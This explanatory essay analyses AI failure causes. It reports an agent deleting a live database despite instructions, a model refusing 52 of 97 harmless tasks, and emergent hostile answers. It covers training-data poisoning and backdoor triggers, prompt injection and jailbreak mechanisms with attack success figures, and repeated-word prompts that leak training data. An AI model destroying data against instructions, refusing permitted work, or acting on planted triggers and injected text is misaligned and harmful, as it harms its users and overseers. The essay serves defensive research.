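Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated behaviour, in which an agent takes a harmful action when it meets a trigger. Their models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and went through all the later training an agent normally gets. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs.

With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the small, medium and large models showed the behaviour on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, where a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Each figure comes from a single run. When Hu and colleagues trained the largest model three times with a bigger dose, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the differences between sizes may be mostly noise. These results don't refute the idea of a constant count, but they show that 250 isn't the right number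 for every behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs, that the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no poisoning worked with fewer than 750 examples.

General damage to a model does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupted. They then compared the models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean material. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

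$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Both *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the share isn't the only factor. Still, adding good text should dilute ordinary junk, but it apparently does little against a narrow association between a trigger and a response. That difference depends on what the bad text teaches, so it can't show whether anyone put the text there on purpose.

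Later training can also weaken or strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on short texts that praised one company over a rival. At the highest dose, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After assistant training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so the effect had nearly disappeared. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the harmful behaviour usually became more common after later training, which taught the models the format of an agent's conversation. A clean test result straight after the first stage of training therefore doesn't show that the data is free of poison.

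### Signs of tampering

A document's history is probably the best evidence of intent. Investigators can find out which site it came from, who could write to that site and when the text appeared. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls (automated sweeps of the web) and treating newly submitted user text as riskier. Hundreds of new accounts making the same odd claim in the week before a crawl would be suspicious. But a news event or popular joke can also cause a burst of similar posts, and a change to a website's template can add the same line to thousands of pages overnight. A patient attacker can avoid a burst by posting slowly. Investigators can't make any of these checks if the developer kept only the cleaned text, without addresses and dates.

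Passing the developer's quality filters is weak evidence that a document wasn't poisoned. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments by replacing real ones in saved copies of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters of an open data pipeline. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the pages with the original comments.

Planted documents may also cluster, by sharing phrases or coming from the same few sites, but ordinary web text clusters too because it is full of licence notices, product descriptions and copies of the same news report. A lack of clustering does not rule out poisoning, since an attacker can have a language model vary the topic and style of each document, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiments.

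Another sign of poisoning is behaviour that appears only after one rare string. Most mistakes in data don't depend on a single phrase, but glitch tokens do, and nobody planted those. A website could also create a backdoor by accident. If a bug in a forum's software printed an error code in the middle of posts, followed by a long run of corrupted characters, a few hundred such pages would look a lot like the doctored documents in the 2025 study. A model trained on them might well produce gibberish whenever the error code appeared in a prompt.

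But a real attack may have an ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues found that a kind of text that could easily occur in a user's own request worked much better as a trigger than a rare string. After all the later training, their largest model showed the behaviour on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. Slanted opinions, like those in the company comparisons, need no trigger.

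A model's preference for a company's products doesn't prove that the company poisoned the training data. The texts that Graf and colleagues wrote praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. If a commercial model showed one of these preferences, people would suspect the favoured company, but satisfied customers write similar things without being paid. Some attackers only want amusement, and a rival could plant clumsy praise to get the company into trouble. Text that has no use for a human reader is more suspicious, though website owners have written text for search engines for decades.

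Even a good clue can be weak evidence if poisoning is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers cause 10 out of every 1,000 failures that come from training data, and that a rare trigger is present in 80% of the attacks and 5% of the accidents. That gives 8 attacks and about 50 accidents with a rare trigger, so an investigator who finds one is looking at an attack only 14% of the time. Now suppose the documents also appeared in a sudden burst, which happens in 70% of attacks and 7% of accidents. If the two clues are independent, the probability of an attack rises to

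$$\frac{8 \times 0.70}{8 \times 0.70 + 49.5 \times 0.07} \approx 62\%$$

But the clues may well not be independent. The faulty forum would produce both a rare trigger and a burst of similar pages, so finding the burst after finding the trigger would add much less evidence than it does in this calculation.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Narrow training data can make a model hostile across many subjects, which may look like sabotage. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

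In a control experiment, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer-security class. The training data contained the same code, but the trained model's hostile answers disappeared. Training can therefore respond to a purpose that is apparent from the text, though still not to the supplier's unstated purpose. In another version, only requests containing a trigger were answered with insecure code, and the trained model gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present.

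A company could get a similar result without malice by fine-tuning a model on code from careless programmers. It would probably need a lot of bad code. Every example in the main experiment was insecure, and real collections of code are mixed.

In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), experimenters told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had become hostile after training on insecure code. The student trained on its numbers gave hostile answers nearly 10% of the time, although the experimenters had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

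The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The trait can therefore spread through unrelated text.

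Many developers train new models on text written by older ones, so they could pass on a trait this way without knowing it. An attacker could do the same deliberately. Developers wouldn't detect either by reading the data, but they might by checking a record of which model wrote it. They can also fine-tune an unrelated model on the same data. If the trait doesn't appear in that model, the cause is probably a pattern specific to the first model family and not the meaning of the text.

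### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, also treats the case as an attack. It lists Tay under poisoning because the system trained on some past conversations, and these tainted later ones. Anyone with a Twitter account could send Tay messages, and the paper notes that the attackers needed no special privileges and broke no access rule.

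The label "poisoning" fits the messages of users who set out to make Tay offensive, but not those of people who were simply rude to a chatbot, even though both could have had the same effect on the training. According to press reports at the time, Tay produced some of its worst posts by repeating users' words at their request, not as a result of training. That feature was part of the system design and worked as built. The deliberate poisoning could succeed only because Microsoft let Tay learn from strangers without adequate filtering, which was also a fault in the system design. Microsoft could have prevented much of the harm without knowing anyone's motives.

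### When intent matters

Intent makes little difference to the repair. Developers can remove the bad documents and retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them. If that is too expensive, they can continue training on clean text, but this is less reliable. In the Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training weakened the switch to German only slowly, and the speed depended on how the doctored text had been spread through the earlier training. The behaviour that Hu and colleagues implanted survived every later stage of training in many of their runs. After either repair, developers need to test the model with the trigger, if they know it.

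Intent matters for liability. A person who planted documents on purpose may owe damages or face prosecution, while someone whose forum software had a bug probably won't. The developer may be liable for poor checks in both cases. The weights and documents can't prove intent on their own, so a claim against a particular person would need evidence such as account records, messages or payments.

Intent also determines how far developers should search for other problems. If the forum bug was the cause, they only need to look for other pages made by the same software. An attacker who planted one trigger may have planted others, with different wording and on unrelated sites, and removing the known documents would leave those in place. Developers who suspect an attack should therefore check everything from the same accounts and sites, and warn others who trained on the same crawl. If they can't tell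 whether it was an attack, it is usually safer to assume it was when searching.

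## Where the weakness behind prompt injection and jailbreaking lies

Unlike poisoned text, which is absorbed into a model's weights, the text of a prompt injection or a jailbreak usually stays in the record of the conversation, so an investigator can often read exactly what the attacker wrote. It is harder to tell which vulnerability, or internal fault, the text exploited. One way to find out is to look for the same failure in conversations without an attacker, such as the one in which the web assistant obeyed a language exercise.

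### How outside text becomes an instruction

Suppose a user asks an e-mail assistant to summarise a message. The software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the message into one string, usually with markers to show where each part begins and ends. The network then looks up a vector for each token. In a standard model, the word "send" gets the same vector whether it came from the user or the message. Attention then lets all the tokens influence one another, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

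The markers are also just tokens. Training can teach a model to give less weight to commands that follow a certain marker, but this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in the message from having the same effect as a sentence from the user. If the software carries out every tool call the model writes, that sentence can make the assistant send an e-mail.

A model can act on a request in the text it is processing even when there is no attack. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up Phi-3-medium, an open Microsoft model, as an e-mail client. They told it to summarise some messages and never to act on requests inside them. One sender described a team-building event and asked for a short reply to confirm receipt. The request was harmless and plainly meant for the human reader, but the model called the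 function for sending e-mail.

To measure how common such mistakes are, they built 9,160 examples, each with a task, some data and a stray question. In one, the model has to judge the mood of a business text to which somebody has added a request for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. The separation score compares what happens when the question is in the data with what happens when it is in the instructions:

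$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{questions answered in the instructions but not in the data}}{\text{questions answered in the instructions}}$$

The nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5, at 56.6%. A carefully worded explanation of which text was data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though it still answered hundreds of the stray questions. GPT-4 had also helped to write the examples, which may have raised its score. The scores are low partly because the test put the data where a user's message normally goes, and developers train models to answer users. Daniel's e-mail is stronger evidence, because there the model disobeyed clear instructions.

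### The comparison with SQL injection

Most programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a piece of SQL into a web form, poorly written software pastes it into its own command, and the database carries it out. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine never interprets the text as part of it.

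In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Many security engineers expect the two to have similar solutions. A database engine handles commands and stored text differently, but inside a language model, he writes, there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions or highlight the data for it, but in his view they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

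David C instead suggests a comparison with what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that somebody without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. For example, he recommends that a model reading somebody's text have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads e-mail from strangers would lose any tool that a stranger shouldn't control. He also advises developers to log failed tool calls, since attackers often need several tries, and not to rely on blocking known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

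The argument describes standard models well and is a good reason to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection. It is weaker as a claim about every possible language model, because "next token" describes only what the network produces. Designers can still change what the network receives or what the surrounding software does with its output. Most of the evidence on where the fault lies comes from attempts to fix it.

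### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can keep the network's architecture and train it to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank web pages and tool results. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs*, a paper from March 2026, reports that this training made a version of GPT-5-Mini more resistant to prompt injections delivered through tools. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, but that test used unsafe requests from users, so the result is more relevant to jailbreaking than to prompt injection.

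System cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, give more direct figures. Schneier (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the test to the security firm Gray Swan and gives the figure for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
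|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These models are probably all transformers, so a tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that training matters a great deal. The companies don't publish their architectures, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

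The number of attempts also matters. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would succeed

$$1 - 0.969^{15} \approx 38\%$$

of the time. The real figure of 20.0% is lower, presumably because some scenarios resist every attempt, but it is still more than six times the rate for one try. VentureBeat reports a steeper rise for the older Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface, from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a rate measured in one product may say little about another.

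In tests of browser agents, Anthropic recorded no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still produce that result at least one time in twenty. A low rate can also be due largely to safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the browser version of Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

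Training for separation used to make models much less useful. When Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models in 2024, average separation rose from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the models answered 50.0% of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%. No such loss was reported for the GPT-5-Mini experiment.

These gains show that the missing boundary doesn't set a fixed failure rate. The architecture could still be at fault, since training can compensate for a weak design, as it apparently does for models' tendency to neglect the middle of long inputs.

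### Marking data inside the network

A more direct test is to change the network and keep the training the same. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave the network two versions of every token's vector, one for instructions and one for data. They made the data version by splitting the vector into pairs of numbers and turning each pair through 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \to (-b, a)$$

The new pair has the same length as the old one, and the two are at right angles because

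$$a \cdot (-b) + b \cdot a = 0$$

The network therefore receives different vectors for "send" in a user's request and "send" in an e-mail, starting at the first layer. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 51,800 ordinary instructions, none of them attacks. They compared ASIDE with a standard network that was given markers and a written explanation of which text was data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 points, and the models remained about as useful. On one set of injections hidden in text, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another set, with unfamiliar attacks, it fell only from 45% to 36%, and it rose for one model.

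In a further experiment, a finished ASIDE model received the injected words with the vectors for instructions instead of data. The model then obeyed the injections almost twice as often, although the words and weights were the same. This is good evidence that the rotation itself caused some of the protection.

These experiments come close to the test for an architectural failure. Changing the network while holding the training data and objective constant improved the separation of instructions from data, and the models still worked. But marking data tokens inside the network isn't enough by itself. An earlier design, ISE, adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them, and produced no consistent improvement. A simple classifier could distinguish instructions from data perfectly in ISE's first layer but less well in later layers, so the mark seems to weaken as it passes through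 the network.

Even ASIDE only marks where a token came from. The weights still determine how the model uses that information, which is probably why many attacks still work. David C's claim that the technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data is true of standard networks but not of one with ASIDE, though his doubts about a complete fix still hold. The tests covered single exchanges in which the data was already labeled for the software, but in an ordinary chat, a user may paste an essay and a question into the same message. Nobody has shown how much ASIDE would help a model as heavily trained as Opus 5.

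### Separating control from data in the system design

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, is designed on the assumption that a model may be fooled, so it changes the software around the model. It uses two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program, for example to fetch some meeting notes, summarise them and send the summary to Julie. This model never receives the notes. An interpreter runs the program and passes the notes to a *quarantined* model, which can summarise them but has no access to tools.

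The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record where the information came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, it checks these tags against the developer's policies. An instruction hidden in the notes can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a new recipient to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*.

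CaMeL was tested in systems where a central agent hands work to specialised ones. Each model was tested against 949 attacks, with no extra policies switched on. In the strictest version, multi-CaMeL, agents also keep instructions and data apart when they communicate. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
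| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that beat ordinary CaMeL all worked the same way. One agent safely handled a web page or database entry as data, but the central agent then pasted the result into a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The attacks stopped when multi-CaMeL separated instructions from data between agents as well. This is strong evidence that the fault lies in mixing instructions with data, whether inside one prompt or between two programs.

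CaMeL makes agents less capable. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The main reason is that the privileged model has to plan before the data is read, so it can't easily adapt if the data is unexpected. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences.

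Developers can lose the protection by copying only part of the design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate that applied CaMeL's principle to shell commands. The gate had no measurable effect on attack success, while a specially trained model did. CaMeL's basic separation is also weaker against attacks that falsify facts instead of giving orders. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the separation reduced the success rate of such attacks only from 49.1% to 25.0%. The strictest version, which also tracks indirect influences, stopped them all, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

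CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection, leaves the model's weights and architecture unchanged. Its quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, may still follow an instruction in that text, but CaMeL prevents the harmful action by denying that model access to tools. So when an assistant sends an e-mail because of an instruction on a web page, part of the fault is in the system design, which let untrusted text determine which tools the assistant used.

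### Whether training can do enough

Some researchers call the whole problem architectural. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, classifies 41 patterns of risky behaviour as signs of "architectural failure modes", above all a failure to check where information came from. The explanation is plausible, but he observed only the models' outputs, so he couldn't tell whether the architecture or the training caused the behaviour.

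Others stress how quickly the figures are falling. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who calls Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". The strongest support from outside the company is probably GPT-5.5's score of zero without CaMeL. But attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 20.8% of the cases in Gray Swan's test, where attackers had 15 attempts. A model can therefore score perfectly on a fixed set of attacks and still be seriously vulnerable to more persistent ones, as Peters-Gill and colleagues also caution. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

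Schneier, a security expert, holds that preventing these attacks is impossible in general but improving in specific cases. This seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement. The architecture and system design make the failure possible, and training affects how often it happens. Whether the remaining rate is acceptable depends on what the assistant can do and how many people an attacker can reach. At the 2.0% rate, an attack on 10,000 assistants would succeed against 200. That may be tolerable for software that only writes summaries, but hardly for software that can make payments. Developers can lower the risk with training, but assistants with dangerous tools also need limits that work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

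### Why safety training gives way

In a typical jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data wouldn't stop it, so the weakness must be something other than the lack of one. CaMeL, for instance, treats the user's request as trusted.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of jailbreaking. The first, *competing objectives*, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the first two aims. The second, *mismatched generalisation*, arises because safety training covers a much smaller range of text than the rest of the model's training. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse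 it.

They used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were then among the strongest models. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 from a set based on the companies' own safety tests. In one control experiment, they reversed the instructions that discouraged a refusal but left the harmful request unchanged. GPT-4 no longer gave any harmful answers, which supports the explanation. The success rates are out of date because developers have since trained their models against such attacks.

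Later work suggests that safety training can also be shallow. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that their answers to harmful requests differed mainly in the first few tokens. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, so a model can do well in safety training by learning those openings and changing little else. If an answer begins without a refusal, the model tends to continue it. Qi and colleagues then trained models on examples in which an answer begins to comply and then refuses, which made several kinds of attack less effective.

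Honest users can run into the same faults. A model might answer a dangerous question in a language that its safety training barely covered, though it would have refused in English. The conflict between objectives also causes needless refusals. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. If the company's own figures are right, better training can ease the conflict.

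This evidence suggests that the weakness lies more in the training than in the architecture. A network has no tendency to refuse requests until developers train it to, and Qi and colleagues made refusals more robust in the same network by using different examples and a different training loss. Researchers have done less to test whether a new architecture would make safety training hold better, so the argument is incomplete.

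There is also a theoretical argument that no amount of such training can finish the job. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Suppose the bad component starts with a small share α, and each sentence of a prompt is *r* times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the odds that the model continues in the bad component's manner after *n* sentences are

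$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, r^n$$

If α is one in a million and *r* is 10, six sentences bring the odds to even. If *r* is only 1.1, it takes about 145. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer lengthens the necessary prompt, but a long enough prompt still exists unless the probability of that behaviour is exactly zero.

The theorem gives a reason to doubt that more training will eliminate jailbreaks. It applies to any model that meets its assumptions, not just transformers. Real models may not meet those assumptions. They may not divide neatly into two components, and training might make them more cautious as a prompt becomes more suspicious. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate filter that checks the answer before the user sees it.

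### Cisco's decision to merge the two attacks

Despite these differences, Cisco put both attacks under "Goal Hijacking" in 2026, in the second version of its taxonomy of AI security risks. The first version used that category for prompt injection and had a separate top-level category for jailbreaking. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that many techniques work for both attacks and that experts often disagreed about the hardest cases, so software that had to tell the categories apart was learning from unreliable labels. Lower levels of the taxonomy now record the source of the input and the relevant defences.

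Treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as one category makes sense for detecting attacks, because a filter can block a suspicious message without classifying it as one or the other. Some attacks also depend on both weaknesses. For example, text in a document can get the model to treat it as an instruction and then produce something its safety training forbids. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish the two terms but accept that a jailbreak can be the goal of a prompt injection.

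Diagnosis suffers more when prompt injection and jailbreaking are counted together, because they need different repairs. An assistant that obeys a web page needs a firmer boundary between instructions and data, or fewer privileges. Training it to refuse harmful requests would not have stopped the reply to Daniel, because confirming receipt of an e-mail is harmless. A chatbot that gives its own user forbidden instructions needs better safety training or a filter on its answers. Somebody who counts incidents by Cisco's top-level category can't tell how many need each repair. Cisco's lower-level categories keep much of the distinction, but only if the person who files the report fills them in.

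Cisco also added a category called Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go off course "without an identifiable external instruction". Its example is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly not to change anything. If a user, an attacker, a tool or a document introduced the new direction, Cisco classifies the case as Goal Hijacking. The reply to Daniel would therefore count as Goal Hijacking even though nobody attacked the system, so that category doesn't measure how often people attack AI systems.

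The new category has also taken over the code OB-002, which stood for jailbreaking in the first version. An old incident report that gives only the code would now appear to describe an agent that misbehaved on its own.

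## Attacks and accidents that set off a different kind of fault

Unlike prompt injections and jailbreaks, which work because of what their text means, some inputs cause failures despite having little meaning. An attacker can send them on purpose, but a spreadsheet, a crowded server or a badly configured test can have the same effect by accident, so investigators have to identify the fault inside the system separately from its trigger. It helps to write such a failure as a chain of trigger, internal fault, error and consequence.

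### A word repeated too many times

When researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, it did so several hundred times and then began producing other text, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Much of this text was nonsense, but some came directly from the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that ChatGPT emitted training text 150 times as often under this prompt as in normal use.

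The internal fault was less obvious than the trigger. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces it to *attention sinks*, tokens that draw most of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token in a text. A transformer has many attention heads, and each one divides its attention among the tokens so far in shares that add up to 1. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token.

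Models depend on these sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how a model's perplexity rises by orders of magnitude when it keeps only recent tokens in memory and the first few drop out. Keeping just four of those first tokens returns perplexity to its earlier level. Researchers still disagree about whether a sink only absorbs unneeded attention or also stores information for later.

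To create an attention sink, a network must identify the first token. In Llama 2, the model that Yona and colleagues studied most closely, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. Its output therefore contains only its own content, which marks it as the first. In a slightly later layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this mark by adding very large numbers to the token's internal vector, and the layers after that direct most of their attention to the enlarged vector.

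A long run of one word produces the same mark. The output of an attention head at a given position is, apart from a final fixed transformation,

$$\text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

where α is the share of attention that token *j* receives and *v* is its content. If all the tokens are identical, every *v* is the same, and because the shares add up to 1 the output is simply *v*. A single token on its own would give exactly the same result.

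A real prompt also contains an instruction, which normally lets the model tell the two cases apart. Suppose the instruction has nine tokens and every token gets equal attention. After 10 repeats, the instruction receives 9/19 of the attention, or 47%. After 1,000 repeats, it receives 0.9%. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the model's representation of the last repeated word approaches its representation of the word alone. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) had already shown that transformers have trouble telling long repetitive sequences apart, and that low-precision numbers make this worse.

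The trigger is a long run of identical tokens. The fault is the network's way of recognising the first token, which can't distinguish a run from a single word. The error is a set of enlarged vectors that draw attention to the repeated words, which causes the model to write something unrelated.

### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The early steps in this chain are well supported. When Yona and colleagues switched off the sink neurons in four models, the enlarged vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeated words. The number of repeats needed to create a sink varied from 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in Llama 3, and some words never created one in Llama 2.

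Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary texts to attend only to itself. In Llama 3.2, the share of attention heads that treated this token as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%. They then gave five models 64-token runs of a repeated token, some with one different token near the start. In three models, the extreme values consistently appeared where a token had only identical tokens before it, and they subsided after the different token. The effect was weaker and less regular in Mistral and a small Pythia model. Changing the first token's position code had little effect on its sink, so the causal mask is a more likely cause than the position encoding.

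The last link, from a confused model to leaked training text, is much weaker. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how it works. In their example, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters responded to 50 repeats of a short word with a passage on 3D printing that resembles a website in its training data. But most introductions to 3D printing explain the same steps, so the model could have written this without copying anything. Kiya and colleagues also found only a weak connection between repetition and sinks in a Pythia model, although theirs was much smaller.

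The 2023 study has better evidence of copying, but it was done without access to ChatGPT's internal states, so it can't show that sinks were responsible. A leak also requires another internal fault, memorisation of the leaked text, so part of the cause lies in the training data or in how developers trained on it.

### The repair and its side effects

Yona and colleagues repaired the fault by editing the running model. Their patch records how active the sink neuron is at the second token, where there should be no sink, and sets the neuron to that value at every later token, leaving the first token's sink in place. In the examples they show, the patched model no longer drifts, but they don't report how often the patch works.

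They checked for side effects by running five standard benchmarks on three models. The changes in the 15 scores ranged from a fall of 1.83 points to a rise of 0.97, which they consider negligible. That is probably right, although Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a given model's scores would all fall by chance about one time in 32.

The benchmarks use short questions, so they reveal little about performance on long documents. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can also become local sinks. If a model uses these local sinks, the patch could interfere with that use, and the benchmarks might not show the damage.

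A filter that rejects requests for endless repetition would have no such side effects, but it would block only the known trigger, and Yona and colleagues found that other inputs reach the same neurons. They concede that their own patch does not remove the weakness, which comes from the causal mask.

Changing the architecture may go further. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that design and training choices could suppress either the sinks or the extreme values without making a model worse at predicting text. One popular change is to add a *gate*, which lets an attention head output almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gates eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a smaller effect, in which the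 sinks mostly stayed in place but received 2.8 to 5.4 times less attention. DeepSeek-V4 has a built-in parameter to absorb surplus attention, but according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, the first token can still receive a lot of attention. Weaker sinks should make the repeated-word failure harder to trigger, but developers would have to test that with long runs of repeated words.

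### Repetition without an attacker

The network does the same calculation on a run of identical tokens whether it was produced by accident or as an attack. An exported spreadsheet with thousands of zeros in one column could therefore trigger the same fault as a deliberate prompt. Such accidents are probably uncommon because the run has to be long and unbroken. Commas or line breaks between the zeros would interrupt it, and many tokenizers merge a row of dashes or spaces into a few tokens.

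Models also produce repetition themselves. *ExpConCAD* (2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions into technical designs. When the system used Qwen3.5-27B, 8.5% to 10% of samples ended in a loop of duplicated text that filled the context window. This didn't happen with GPT-5. The paper associates the loops with limited reasoning ability on hard cases. Attention sinks may not be involved, since the loops repeat whole passages.

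Repetition can also trigger a different fault. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models copy random letters almost perfectly but often stop too early or too late when a string contains long runs of one letter. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw similar mistakes in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of their tasks was the ordinary job of turning a list of measurements from a simulated physics experiment into a list for a Python program.

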